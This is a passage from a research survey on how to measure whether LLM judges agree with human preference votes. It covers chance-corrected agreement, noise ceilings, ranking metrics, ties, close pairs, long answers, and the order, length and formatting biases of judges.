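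A kappa near 0.48 is still a fair summary of these judges when ties count. It also fits the original MT-Bench study, in which GPT-4 agreed with raters 66% of the time with ties included, a kappa of 0.49 with chance at 33%. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) report that three of the benchmark's expert raters agreed with each other no more often, at 66% on a sample of 120 comparisons, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.49. The low kappas therefore don't show that the judges are worse than people.

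The audit's results on repeatability are better supported. For 17 of the judges, Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave almost identical verdicts each time, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs on MT-Bench, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Because every pair was shown in both orders, a judge with no position bias would have favoured each position equally often. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time.

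Agreement with preferences also predicted accuracy poorly. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of the reason is that the judges score so similarly on MT-Bench, where their kappas span only 0.14, compared with 0.60 on JudgeBench.

### The ceiling set by noisy votes

Even a perfect judge would not agree with every human vote. A simple model turns the 81% agreement between two MT-Bench raters (with ties left out) into a ceiling. Assume that the majority of people favour one answer in each pair, and that every voter picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two voters agree when both pick it or both miss it:

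p² + (1 − p)² = 0.81, so p ≈ 0.89

Each person therefore matches the majority view about 89% of the time. A judge that always matched the majority would agree with 89% of individual votes, the highest rate any judge could reach. The study reported a similar figure, 90%, for agreement between individual raters and the majority.

GPT-4 agreed with single votes 85% of the time. If it matches the majority view with probability j, then

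j·p + (1 − j)(1 − p) = 0.85, so j ≈ 0.94

Under these assumptions, GPT-4 matched the majority view more often than the typical rater did, and most of its apparent errors came from noise in the votes.

The weakest assumption here is that the error rate is the same for every pair, because some pairs are much easier than others. Suppose people split 94 to 6 on 79% of pairs and almost evenly on the rest. Two people would still agree 81% of the time. A judge that matched the majority on every clear pair and chose at random on the others would still agree with 85% of votes, but it would match the majority on only about 90% of pairs instead of 94%, with all of its failures on the closely split pairs. The highest agreement a judge can reach with single votes can also change. If people were unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people would again agree 81% of the time, but no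 judge could agree with more than 81% of single votes.

Independence is also doubtful, because the MT-Bench raters, mostly graduate students, may share tastes that other users lack. In that case, the calculation measures closeness to their own majority view. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, a 2024 comparison across 20 language tasks, similarly warns that people and models may appear aligned because similar biases affect both. A shared taste for confident prose, for example, would raise agreement without making either a better judge of the answers.

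The two percentages also come from different sets of comparisons, because only the 85% excludes pairs on which GPT-4 reversed its verdict. Those pairs were probably close calls, so excluding them favours GPT-4 by an unknown amount.

### Rare failures and wide ranges of quality

When most labels in a dataset are right, a checker can score well by approving nearly everything. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found this in grammar tests built from pairs of sentences, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. About 20 crowdworkers voted on each of the 348 English pairs. On 19 pairs, no more than half of the voters chose the sentence meant to be acceptable, so a good checker would flag those pairs.

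Three models chose the better sentence in each pair. Tang and Qu compared the models' choices with those of one, three or five people, using the remaining votes as the standard.

| Validator | Agreement with the majority | Share of flawed pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three LLMs, separately | 94–95% | 9–20% |
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Five people, by majority | 93% | 44% |

The models had the highest agreement even though they missed at least four in five of the flawed pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a more sensible measure. The published figures for flagging imply kappas of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for the models, 0.2 for one person and 0.3 for five people. These estimates are rough because there were only 19 flawed pairs. The preregistered comparison between the best model setup and three people was inconclusive. The gap between the models and one person was much smaller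 on a larger French dataset with 112 flawed pairs, where the models flagged 38–46% and the person flagged 50%.

The main LLM validator tended to wrongly flag pairs that other language models found hard. Tang and Qu tested ten other models on the pairs whose labels people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs the validator had wrongly flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting everything it flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. A replication in Dutch found a gap of 13.4 points. A benchmark builder who relied on the 95% agreement would have removed many valid items that language models find hard and made the models look better than they are.

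Correlations between scores have a different weakness, because they rise with the spread of quality in the sample. If two raters see the same underlying quality, with variance V, and each adds independent error with variance E, their scores correlate at V / (V + E). If E stays the same, their scores will therefore correlate more strongly on a mixture of good and terrible answers than on answers of similar quality.

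In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a version of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Under the formula, the spread in quality must have been more than five times the typical rater's error. If the spread were a fifth as wide and the raters just as careful, the correlation would fall to about 0.54. Tiwari did not test this, and we can't tell from the formula how much of the agreement came from spread and how much from careful rating. Still, the calculation shows why 0.967 shouldn't serve as the human benchmark for a study of strong models whose answers are all fairly good.

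A wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee a high correlation, either. Two small open models scored the same answers, and both were highly repeatable, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. Llama 3 8B gave the same score three times in a row on 97% of the answers, yet its scores averaged 23 points higher than the human ones. Correlation would not reveal this leniency, because adding 23 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

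### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on rankings

Many users of LLM judges care more about which model wins overall than about single verdicts. For them, a few errors that all favour one model can do more harm than a larger number of random ones. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 60% of requests. A judge that reverses a random 20% of the human verdicts will put X's win rate at 56%, so X still wins. A second judge reverses only 12% of the verdicts, always in favour of Y. It agrees with people more often, 88% against 80%, but it puts X's win rate at 48% and so wrongly ranks Y above X.

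In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested how well 48 judges rank systems. The judges were eight reward models and ten LLMs, each LLM with four kinds of prompt. Every judge scored answers from 63 systems to 500 requests. Gera and colleagues then used Kendall's tau to compare each judge's ranking with the one from Arena's human votes. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. The best judge reached 0.83, which means that it ordered about one pair in twelve differently from the voters.

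The judges that did best on RewardBench, which tests single verdicts, were not always the best at ranking systems. Some judges were also more decisive than people. Where voters preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This is the scale problem at the level of whole systems, and it has little effect on rankings.

Biases towards particular systems do more damage. Gera and colleagues measured them as the difference between a system's win rate under the judge and its win rate under human votes, after correcting for decisiveness. Most judges favoured a model called Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They undervalued an older version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking and had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Judges whose biases varied more from system to system tended to rank the systems less accurately,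 with a correlation of −0.56. But people voted on different requests from those the judges saw, so some of these differences may come from the requests rather than from bias.

A wide spread in model quality can inflate agreement on rankings, just as it can inflate correlations. Suppose a judge orders five strong models no better than chance, getting five of the ten pairs right. Its tau is zero. Add five much weaker models that it places correctly, and it gets 40 of 45 pairs right, for a tau of 0.78, but it still orders the strong models no better than chance. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes this argument about search engines, where researchers usually want to compare a few of the best systems. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) likewise object that researchers validate judges under conditions that differ from model development, where the systems being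 compared are closer in ability.

Agreement between judges and people on individual verdicts is weak evidence that they agree on rankings, and vice versa. Among the five judges that Han and Kim tested, the median kappa was only 0.22, while tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. For training data, agreement on verdicts matters more, because each label goes into the dataset individually.

### Tests for replacing a rater

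None of these coefficients has an obvious threshold for deciding that a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed the alternative annotator test for this decision. It compares the judge with individual human raters, and requires at least three of them and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled.

The test removes one rater at a time and checks, on each item, whether the judge or the removed rater agrees better with the remaining raters. It then compares how often each does at least as well as the other, with an allowance in the judge's favour because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters in significance tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than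 the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With the right prompt, at least one model passed the test on every dataset except MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o did at least as well as the removed expert on 77% of comparisons, counting the many draws, but it did not significantly beat any of the three experts. This doesn't show that it was worse than them. Most comparisons had only two raters, so removing one left a single person to compare against, and a judge rarely passes the test when the raters disagree a lot.

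*AltRA-Test* (2026) drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement among the labels falls. Models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

Both tests measure how well a judge agrees with a group of people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge gets the highest possible score by always predicting the majority vote. This is a reasonable goal if the minority votes are noise, but if they reflect stable tastes, a judge with the highest possible score leaves those tastes out.

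A single verdict may also fail to express what a rater thinks. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a forced choice, in which raters pick one option, and a response set, in which they mark every option they find reasonable. When several options seem reasonable, a forced choice also depends on how the rater decides between them, and people and LLM judges may decide differently.

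Suppose people and a judge all consider either of two answers a reasonable winner. When they have to choose one, people pick the longer answer half the time and the judge always picks it. They agree on only 50% of these forced choices, even though their response sets, the answers each considers reasonable, are identical. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected through forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

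A study of bias needs forced choices as well as response sets. Only the forced choices reveal the judge's tendency to pick the longer answer, and that tendency would enter a training dataset. Collecting both would show whether the judge differs from people about quality or only in how it chooses between answers of similar quality.

### Does equal agreement justify replacement?

An agreement rate measures how often an LLM judge's verdicts differ from people's, but not which way they differ. The usual argument for replacing a person with an LLM judge is that it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, but that isn't enough to justify the replacement, even if both rates are measured fairly.

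Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers of unequal length and choose the longer answer in 550 of them. Two judges each agree with people on 850 pairs. In its 150 disagreements, the first judge chooses the longer answer 75 times and the shorter answer 75 times, so it also chooses the longer answer 550 times in total. The second judge chooses the longer answer in all 150 of its disagreements, for a total of 700. Percent agreement is 85% for both judges. Kappa, computed on the labels "longer" and "shorter", is 0.70 for the first judge and 0.69 for the second.

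The agreement rate limits how biased a judge can be. A judge that differs from people on 15% of pairs can't choose the longer answer more than 15 percentage points more often than they do. But this limit is loose, and it applies only to the whole sample. If requests for advice make up a tenth of the pairs, a judge could disagree with people on all of them and still reach 90% agreement overall.

The comparison with people is also misleading because a dataset usually contains votes from many of them. Two people who agree 81% of the time may differ because one likes detail and the other likes brevity. In a large group, such differences partly cancel, and the labels reflect the group's average taste. When a single judge labels the whole dataset, its biases are the same on every pair, so they don't cancel. Agreeing with people as often as two people agree with each other might justify adding the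 judge to a panel, but not replacing the panel with it.

A study has to count disagreements by direction to tell the two judges in the example apart. The split is 75 to 75 for the first judge and 150 to 0 for the second. Repeating the count for each type of request would also reveal a judge that favors long answers on advice and short ones on factual questions, since these two biases could cancel out in the total.

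## Long answers and pairs of nearly equal quality

The direction of a judge's disagreements matters most when two answers are about equally good, because even a small bias can decide the verdict. Agreement rates are least informative on these pairs. Long answers are a separate problem because they take minutes to read, and people who don't finish them may vote on a general impression.

### Why agreement falls on close pairs

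As with the MT-Bench votes, a judge agrees with individual votes most often if it always picks the answer the majority prefers. The more evenly people split on a pair, the lower that agreement is.

| How the pair splits voters | Two voters agree | Best possible judge agrees with a voter | Worst possible judge agrees with a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 82% | 90% | 10% |
| 70–30 | 58% | 70% | 30% |
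| 55–45 | 50.5% | 55% | 45% |

When people split 55 to 45 on a pair, a judge can agree with at most 55% of them. Picking the less popular answer lowers agreement by only 10 points, compared with 80 points on a pair that splits people 90 to 10.

A length bias is more likely to change a judge's verdict when the two answers are close in quality. A 55–45 split in human votes corresponds to log-odds of 0.20 for the popular answer, and a 90–10 split to 2.20. Suppose that in both pairs the less popular answer is 100 words longer, and that the judge has a length bias of 0.3 per 100 words. Its log-odds for the popular answer fall to −0.10 on the close pair and 1.90 on the clear one. A judge whose verdicts rarely vary between runs will then nearly always pick the less popular answer on the close pair, while its verdict on the clear pair stays the same.

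Real votes can follow this pattern closely. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the two authors each labelled 204 comparisons without seeing the judge's output. They agreed on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least confident and 82% of those where it was most confident. If each had picked the judge's preferred answer with the probability the judge assigned to it, they would have agreed 52% and 82% of the time.

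In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged the persuasiveness of arguments agreed on only 56.0% of pairs. If the split were the same on every pair, it would be about 67 to 33, and a perfect judge would match only 67% of their votes.

### Pair difficulty and rankings

Brocai and Becker argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) that researchers reject good judges because of how those judges behave on close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0.2, one outcome is only 1.2 times as likely as the other, so a reversal is ordinary noise. With a gap of 2.2, it is nine times as likely, and a reversal probably means that the judge made a mistake. Agreement rates and measures of position bias count both reversals equally.

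In a simulation, all the judges matched the human verdict on exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in which comparisons they got wrong. The resulting ranking got worse as more of the errors fell on pairs of very unequal quality.

They then tested six small models on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and on 200 student essays with human grades. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, gave the same verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs when the order changed. It did so on 9% of the closest quarter of pairs and 46% of the quarter furthest apart. Its ranking still correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts.

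Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, consistency on the furthest pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.25 for the closest pairs and 0.56 overall, and neither was statistically significant. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Brocai and Becker's argument is convincing for noise, and for order effects when the judge sees both orders, because these average out. It is weaker for biases that consistently favor one system. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers 100 words longer. Every comparison between them is close, and reversing the order doesn't remove the difference in length. If people are indifferent to length, a length bias of 0.3 gives the wordier model a win rate of 57%, and more comparisons only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Brocai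 and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more on leaderboards of closely matched models, but these pairs also matter for training data.

### What length does to human votes

Longer answers most obviously take more time to judge. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians took four minutes on average to rate one medical answer of a few short paragraphs. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took seven minutes to choose between two long responses.

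Research reports take even longer to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank AI-written reports on computer science questions, three at a time, and each ranking took 45–50 minutes. At the average pay of $31 an hour, each of the three pairwise verdicts in a ranking cost about $8, sixteen times as much as a vote in the MT-Bench study.

Raters can skim long texts to save time. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) compares two annual rounds of a translation contest. In the 2019 round, the time people spent rating a document stopped increasing with length beyond 20 segments, and their overall scores correlated less with their scores for individual segments. The paper suggests that a large block of text pushes people towards "safe" scores. Yet agreement on the long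 documents was higher than in 2020, when the interface showed the whole document at once. People who give safe scores to everything will agree more, so high agreement on long texts doesn't prove that the raters read them.

Fatigue can have a similar effect. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. The trend was clear for only two of the three people. Long comparisons probably tire raters sooner, which is a different problem from recruiting inattentive raters.

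*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a protocol designed to prevent both. Its 16 annotators had to read each report in full before comparing them. The guidelines suggested spending 10–15 minutes per pair, flagged any comparison that took under three minutes, and allowed at most 30 pairs a day.

A factual error deep in a long answer is easy to miss. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) planted errors in summaries of short stories and asked people whether particular clauses were faithful to the source. The participants were right 93% of the time, but they knew which clause to check, whereas someone comparing two reports must first notice the claim and then doubt it. To measure how often voters overlook errors, researchers could plant the same error near the beginning of some answers and near the end of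 others.

Raters who don't check details may rely on an overall impression, and longer answers can seem better. The answers in *CQA-Eval* came from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and the physicians' were the shortest. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, while the two models' scored 0.92 and 0.93. When raters judged single sentences, the physicians' answers scored 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had mistaken detail for correctness. Alternatively, some short answers may have left out something important, which raters couldn't see from a single sentence.

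The relationship between length and agreement is not simple. Hwang and colleagues collected the published figures for comparisons of long reports, and agreement between experts ranged from 55% to 84%. Their own study, which had the lowest figure, covered six systems, several of them similar in quality. Agreement rose substantially when they kept only one strong, one middling and one weak system, so how close the answers are in quality may matter more than how long they are.

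The main risk for a study of bias is that voters who skim change the standard the judge is measured against. A judge that finds an error on the fourth page will appear biased if the voters never read that far.

### LFQA-HP-1M

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is the largest collection of preferences on long answers, with 1.3 million pairs of answers to about 300,000 questions that call for detailed explanations. Jahan and colleagues combined three existing datasets and used Llama 4 to keep only the questions that needed a long answer. They recruited no new voters, so the collection is not the large human study that the field lacks.

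One source, SHP-2, had about 900,000 prompts from Reddit, Stack Exchange and similar sites, far more than the other two. Its preferences are inferred from votes on comments. A comment counts as the preferred answer if it has a higher score than one posted earlier. This rule allows for the extra time earlier comments had to collect votes, but there is no guarantee that anyone compared the two answers side by side.

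The paper doesn't report how often people agreed on the preferences. Its agreement figures, 0.65 and 0.55 on Gwet's AC1 (a coefficient similar to kappa), measure how much five annotators agreed on whether a question needed a long answer.

Jahan and colleagues tested three LLM judges on part of a sample of about 5,000 pairs. GPT-4o matched the recorded preference 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each matched it 68% of the time. A logistic regression on nine features of the answers, such as coherence and completeness, also reached 68%. This could mean that the judges are no better than a simple formula, or that all four are close to the highest agreement possible with noisy labels. Repeated votes on some of the pairs would help decide between these explanations.

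When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171. For Llama 4 the split was 232 to 199.

### Allowing ties

The simplest way to handle close pairs is to let people call a tie. The Bradley–Terry model has no ties, so many leaderboards count each one as half a win for both sides. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, compare two older alternatives. In Rao and Kupper's model from 1967, people call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Davidson's model from 1970 gives ties a probability of their own:

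P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

Here d is the difference between the two scores and ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, people call a tie a third of the time when the scores are equal and 24% of the time when they differ by 2. The remaining votes divide between the two answers as in the Bradley–Terry model.

How ties are counted affects how biased or sharp a judge appears. Suppose people prefer answer A in 40 of 100 votes and B in 20, and call the rest ties. A judge that also prefers A two to one but never calls a tie picks A 67 times and B 33 times. If ties count as half-wins, the gap in scores is 0.41 for people and 0.69 for the judge, which makes the judge look 1.7 times as sharp. Davidson's model gives 0.69 for both. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also favors Davidson's model for comparing language models.

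People and judges do differ this much in practice. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn requests. It picked the opposite winner from the voter 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that scored answers by the facts they contained. Most of the extra reversals came from GPT-4.1 calling fewer ties. It also picked the same winner as the voter more times than the fact-based method did. Counting only the cases where both the voter and the method being tested chose a winner, GPT-4.1 matched the voter 68% of the time and the fact-based method 70%.

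A tie may not mean that two models are equally capable. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between ties and the closeness of the models' ratings. Ties were 37% more likely on requests that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Leaving ties out of the rating updates slightly improved predictions of later votes. These results show that the gap between two models' ratings is a poor guide to how close their answers are on a given request. A tie may still be meaningful for a single pair of answers, since a strong and a weak model can answer an easy question equally well.

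It may also explain why a single value of ν fits badly. Ameli and colleagues found that both of the older statistical models had errors above 10% on Arena's ties. They cut these errors about a hundredfold by letting the tendency to tie vary across pairs of language models.

Dropping ties raises agreement between LLM judges too, from 66–76% to 82–91% for the three combinations of judges in *MindTailor* (2026). Forcing a choice keeps the tied pairs in the data and shows which answer people lean toward, though some votes will be guesses. It also takes slightly less time, according to *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021). A study of bias could let people call a tie and then ask which answer they would pick if they had to. It could then compare a judge's choices on the tied pairs with people's, to see, for example, whether the judge picks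 the longer answer more often than people do.

### Graded preferences and repeated votes

Another option is to ask how much better the winner is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them returned after three days to repeat some comparisons with their earlier choices hidden, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Someone with an 80% chance of choosing a particular answer in each pair would repeat their choice at that rate. Much of the disagreement between participants may therefore come from each person's own inconsistency, although ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

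The "slightly better" choices were less consistent than the "much better" ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices, in effect dropping the near-equal pairs.

A graded scale measures the strength of a preference as well as its direction, but people use the grades differently, so one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Response time is a less direct measure of strength, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to rank comparisons by strength within groups, such as the votes of one annotator, since some people are faster than others. With long answers, reading probably takes up most of the response time and hides differences in how quickly people decide.

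Several votes on the same pair measure closeness more directly, but they are less useful if the study keeps only the winner. On a pair that splits people 55 to 45, the majority of three voters picks the more popular answer only 57% of the time, and the majority of nine 62%. The recorded label would not show how evenly people were split. If the study keeps the vote shares, it can test whether the judge's probability of picking A matches the share of people who do, rather than whether the judge picked the right answer.

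*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for text and audio, estimates that moderately reliable preference data would take three times as much annotation and highly reliable data nine times as much.

Averaging human ratings can also make comparisons between LLM judges and people unfair. In one task in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), LLM judges appeared to agree with human raters better than the raters agreed with each other, but the researchers had compared the judges with the average of three raters and people only with other individuals. An average is less noisy than a single rater's score, so it is easier to agree with. When both comparisons used the same kind of reference, the judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement.

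### Judging one claim at a time

Raters can also judge a long answer in parts. LongEval recommended this in 2023, in a study of whether summaries were faithful to their source. Krishna and colleagues had three people judge each of 120 summaries, either as a whole or clause by clause, scoring the latter by the share of clauses judged faithful. Judging by clause reduced the typical spread between raters' scores from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100 on summaries of short stories, and from 14.0 to 7.8 on average over all the settings.

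Some of that improvement comes from averaging, since the average of many small judgments varies less than one large judgment even if nobody reads more carefully. It is still useful, because the estimates became more precise and the order of the systems stayed the same. Raters could also check a random half of the clauses and get a similar ordering of summaries, with a spread 30–40% wider than when they checked them all.

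Bologna and colleagues tested whether this works for other qualities. Six physicians rated 300 medical answers, both as a whole and by rating six sentences sampled from each. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess would use every label equally often.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
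| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Agreement on relevance fell because a sentence may matter only as part of the whole answer. The gain in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because the average correctness rating from single sentences was about 0.97. If 97% of answers passed, two raters passing answers at random at that rate would have a kappa of 0.88, so the physicians may not have found the same errors. Judging six sentences took nearly twice as long as judging the whole answer, but judging three gave similar ratings in about the same time as the whole answer.

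The larger difficulty is that people can agree on claims about two answers and still disagree about which answer they prefer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examines pairs on which people disagree. When raters compared two answers about setting a reminder, they agreed completely about individual attributes, but their agreement on the overall winner was 0.43, the same as for seven people split four to three. Across the cases, the majority of people and the majority of LLM judges matched on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons but on only 13 of 22 overall verdicts.

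We would expect this if people and judges detect the same features but weight them differently. A study that collected only claim-level or attribute labels would find almost perfect agreement and miss the bias. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* also differed in their priorities, with some caring more about relevance and others about citations. Claim-level labels are therefore best collected in addition to overall votes. They can show which answer contains more errors, so that researchers can estimate how much errors affect people's votes and the judge's.

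Highlighting takes less work to provide, but there is weaker evidence that it helps. Krishna and colleagues marked the source sentences most relevant to each clause, and accuracy stayed at 92–93%. The hints saved time on the first few clauses but not over the whole task, perhaps because people soon knew the source well. Highlighting the differences between two answers might help more on close pairs, but it could also lead people to give those differences more weight. Votes cast with highlighting would then reflect the preferences of a more attentive reader than the ordinary user, so they should be kept separate from votes cast without it.

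### Dropping or oversampling close pairs

Many datasets leave out close pairs. The website comparisons in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, for example, exclude all ties and any pair whose outputs differ by less than 5% of their characters. This makes sense when testing a judge's ability, since a judge can't be right or wrong about a pair on which people have no preference. But when studying bias, it removes the pairs where the bias has the most effect.

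Suppose people split 90 to 10 on clear pairs and 55 to 45 on close pairs, and the longer answer is more popular in half the pairs of each kind. An unbiased judge always picks the more popular answer. A biased judge does the same on clear pairs but always picks the longer answer on close ones. People pick the longer answer half the time in every sample.

| Share of close pairs | Agreement, unbiased judge | Agreement, biased judge | Biased judge picks the longer answer |
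|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Half | 72.5% | 70% | 75% |
| Four in five | 62% | 58% | 90% |

The two judges' results are identical when the sample has no close pairs. Oversampling close pairs exposes the bias, but mainly in the last column. The two judges' agreement rates never differ by more than four points, and both look poor. A study that oversamples close pairs should therefore report how often people and the judge each pick the answer with a given feature, alongside any agreement rate.

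Oversampling also makes close pairs look more common than they are. If researchers record each pair's chance of selection, they can correct for this by giving less weight to the kinds of pair they oversampled. A developer can then see both how large the bias is on close pairs and how many labels it would change in ordinary use.

Finding the close pairs is harder. The tested judge's confidence is unreliable here, because a biased judge may be confident about a pair that divides people evenly. A few human votes can mislead too, since two voters disagree 18% of the time even on a 90–10 pair. Brocai and Becker suggest asking people how close two answers are, or using disagreement as a proxy, but they know of no systematic study of how well disagreement reflects the gap in quality. A cautious design would use one set of votes to choose the pairs and a fresh set to measure the bias. If the same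 votes were used for both, pairs chosen because their votes happened to split would look closer than they are.

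## Bias from order, length and presentation

When two answers are close in quality, an LLM judge's verdict may depend on which came first, which is longer or which has headings. Order bias is the easiest to find, because swapping the answers reveals it without any human votes. Detecting biases from length, formatting and tone requires a human baseline, since people respond to these features too.

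### Order

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, showing each pair in both orders. The judges compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The order score below is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 1.

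| Judge | Order score | Verdicts unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.48 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.30 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.16 | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.01 | 68% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87% |
| Average of all twelve | +0.14 | 65% |

The five judges that matched people best all scored within 0.07 of zero. Among the rest, the bias was nearly always towards the first answer. The bias also varied with the question, with an average score of 0.20 when judges compared relevance and 0.06 when they compared naturalness.

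Studies should report both columns, as the results for Qwen3 32B show. Its order score is almost zero, yet it changed its verdict on nearly a third of comparisons when the order was reversed. About two-thirds of those changes were between a win and a tie, and the rest favored the first and second positions almost equally often. The changes may be noise, or the order may push the judge toward the first response on some pairs and the second on others. One verdict per order can't distinguish these explanations, but running each order several times would.

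Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026, not the 2024 paper of the same name) used a quicker test that gave five judges two identical answers. Every judge had an order score of 0.04 or less, and Soumik concluded that order bias had become negligible. But a judge that sees two identical answers can call a tie, and Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges always did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Soumik's five judges, favoured one position 62% of the time in the audit by Norman and colleagues, a score of 0.24 on this scale.

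Another set of pairs in Soumik's data shows how much order bias the test with identical answers missed. Each pair gave the same content once in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold text, and once in plain prose. In the first version of the paper, the markdown answer always came first. Its lead (the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose) was between 0.76 and 0.92 for all five judges, and Soumik called style the dominant bias. The revised version added the same 50 pairs with the prose first. Averaged over both orders, the lead was still 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

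GPT-4o's preference for markdown was at least 0.76 when the markdown answer came first, but averaged only 0.10 across both orders. If its verdicts on the original pairs stayed about the same, it must have preferred the prose by at least 0.56 when the prose came first. Most of its apparent preference for markdown was therefore a preference for whichever answer came first. A study that always puts one kind of answer first can mistake position bias for almost any other bias, even if the judge appears to have no position bias when it compares identical answers.

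Running both orders creates a different problem if a study turns every reversal into a tie. Soumik used this rule on LLMBar, and the five judges' accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7 points. Each LLMBar pair has one answer that is clearly better and another that is superficially appealing. The labels include no ties, so every reversal counted as an error, although the judge was right in one of the two orders. A judge that reversed its verdict on 14% of pairs would lose 7 points without being any worse. Giving half credit for a reversal avoids the loss.

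Order can matter even when a judge scores a single answer against a list of described grades, since some judges tend to choose grades at particular places in the list. Shuffling the list and averaging the scores deals with this, just as swapping the two answers does in a pairwise comparison.

People may have an order bias too. The annotators for *PRIMEAPE* preferred the first answer in 58–64% of their decided judgments on every criterion except safety. The better answers may have come first more often, but the votes can't be used to check this because each pair had one annotator, who presumably saw it in one order. A human study should shuffle the order and record it. Otherwise the reference standard could contain the same bias it is being used to detect in the judge.

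### Length in natural pairs

The simplest way to study length is to compare how often people and LLM judges pick the longer answer in unaltered pairs. A regression can estimate weights for several features at once.

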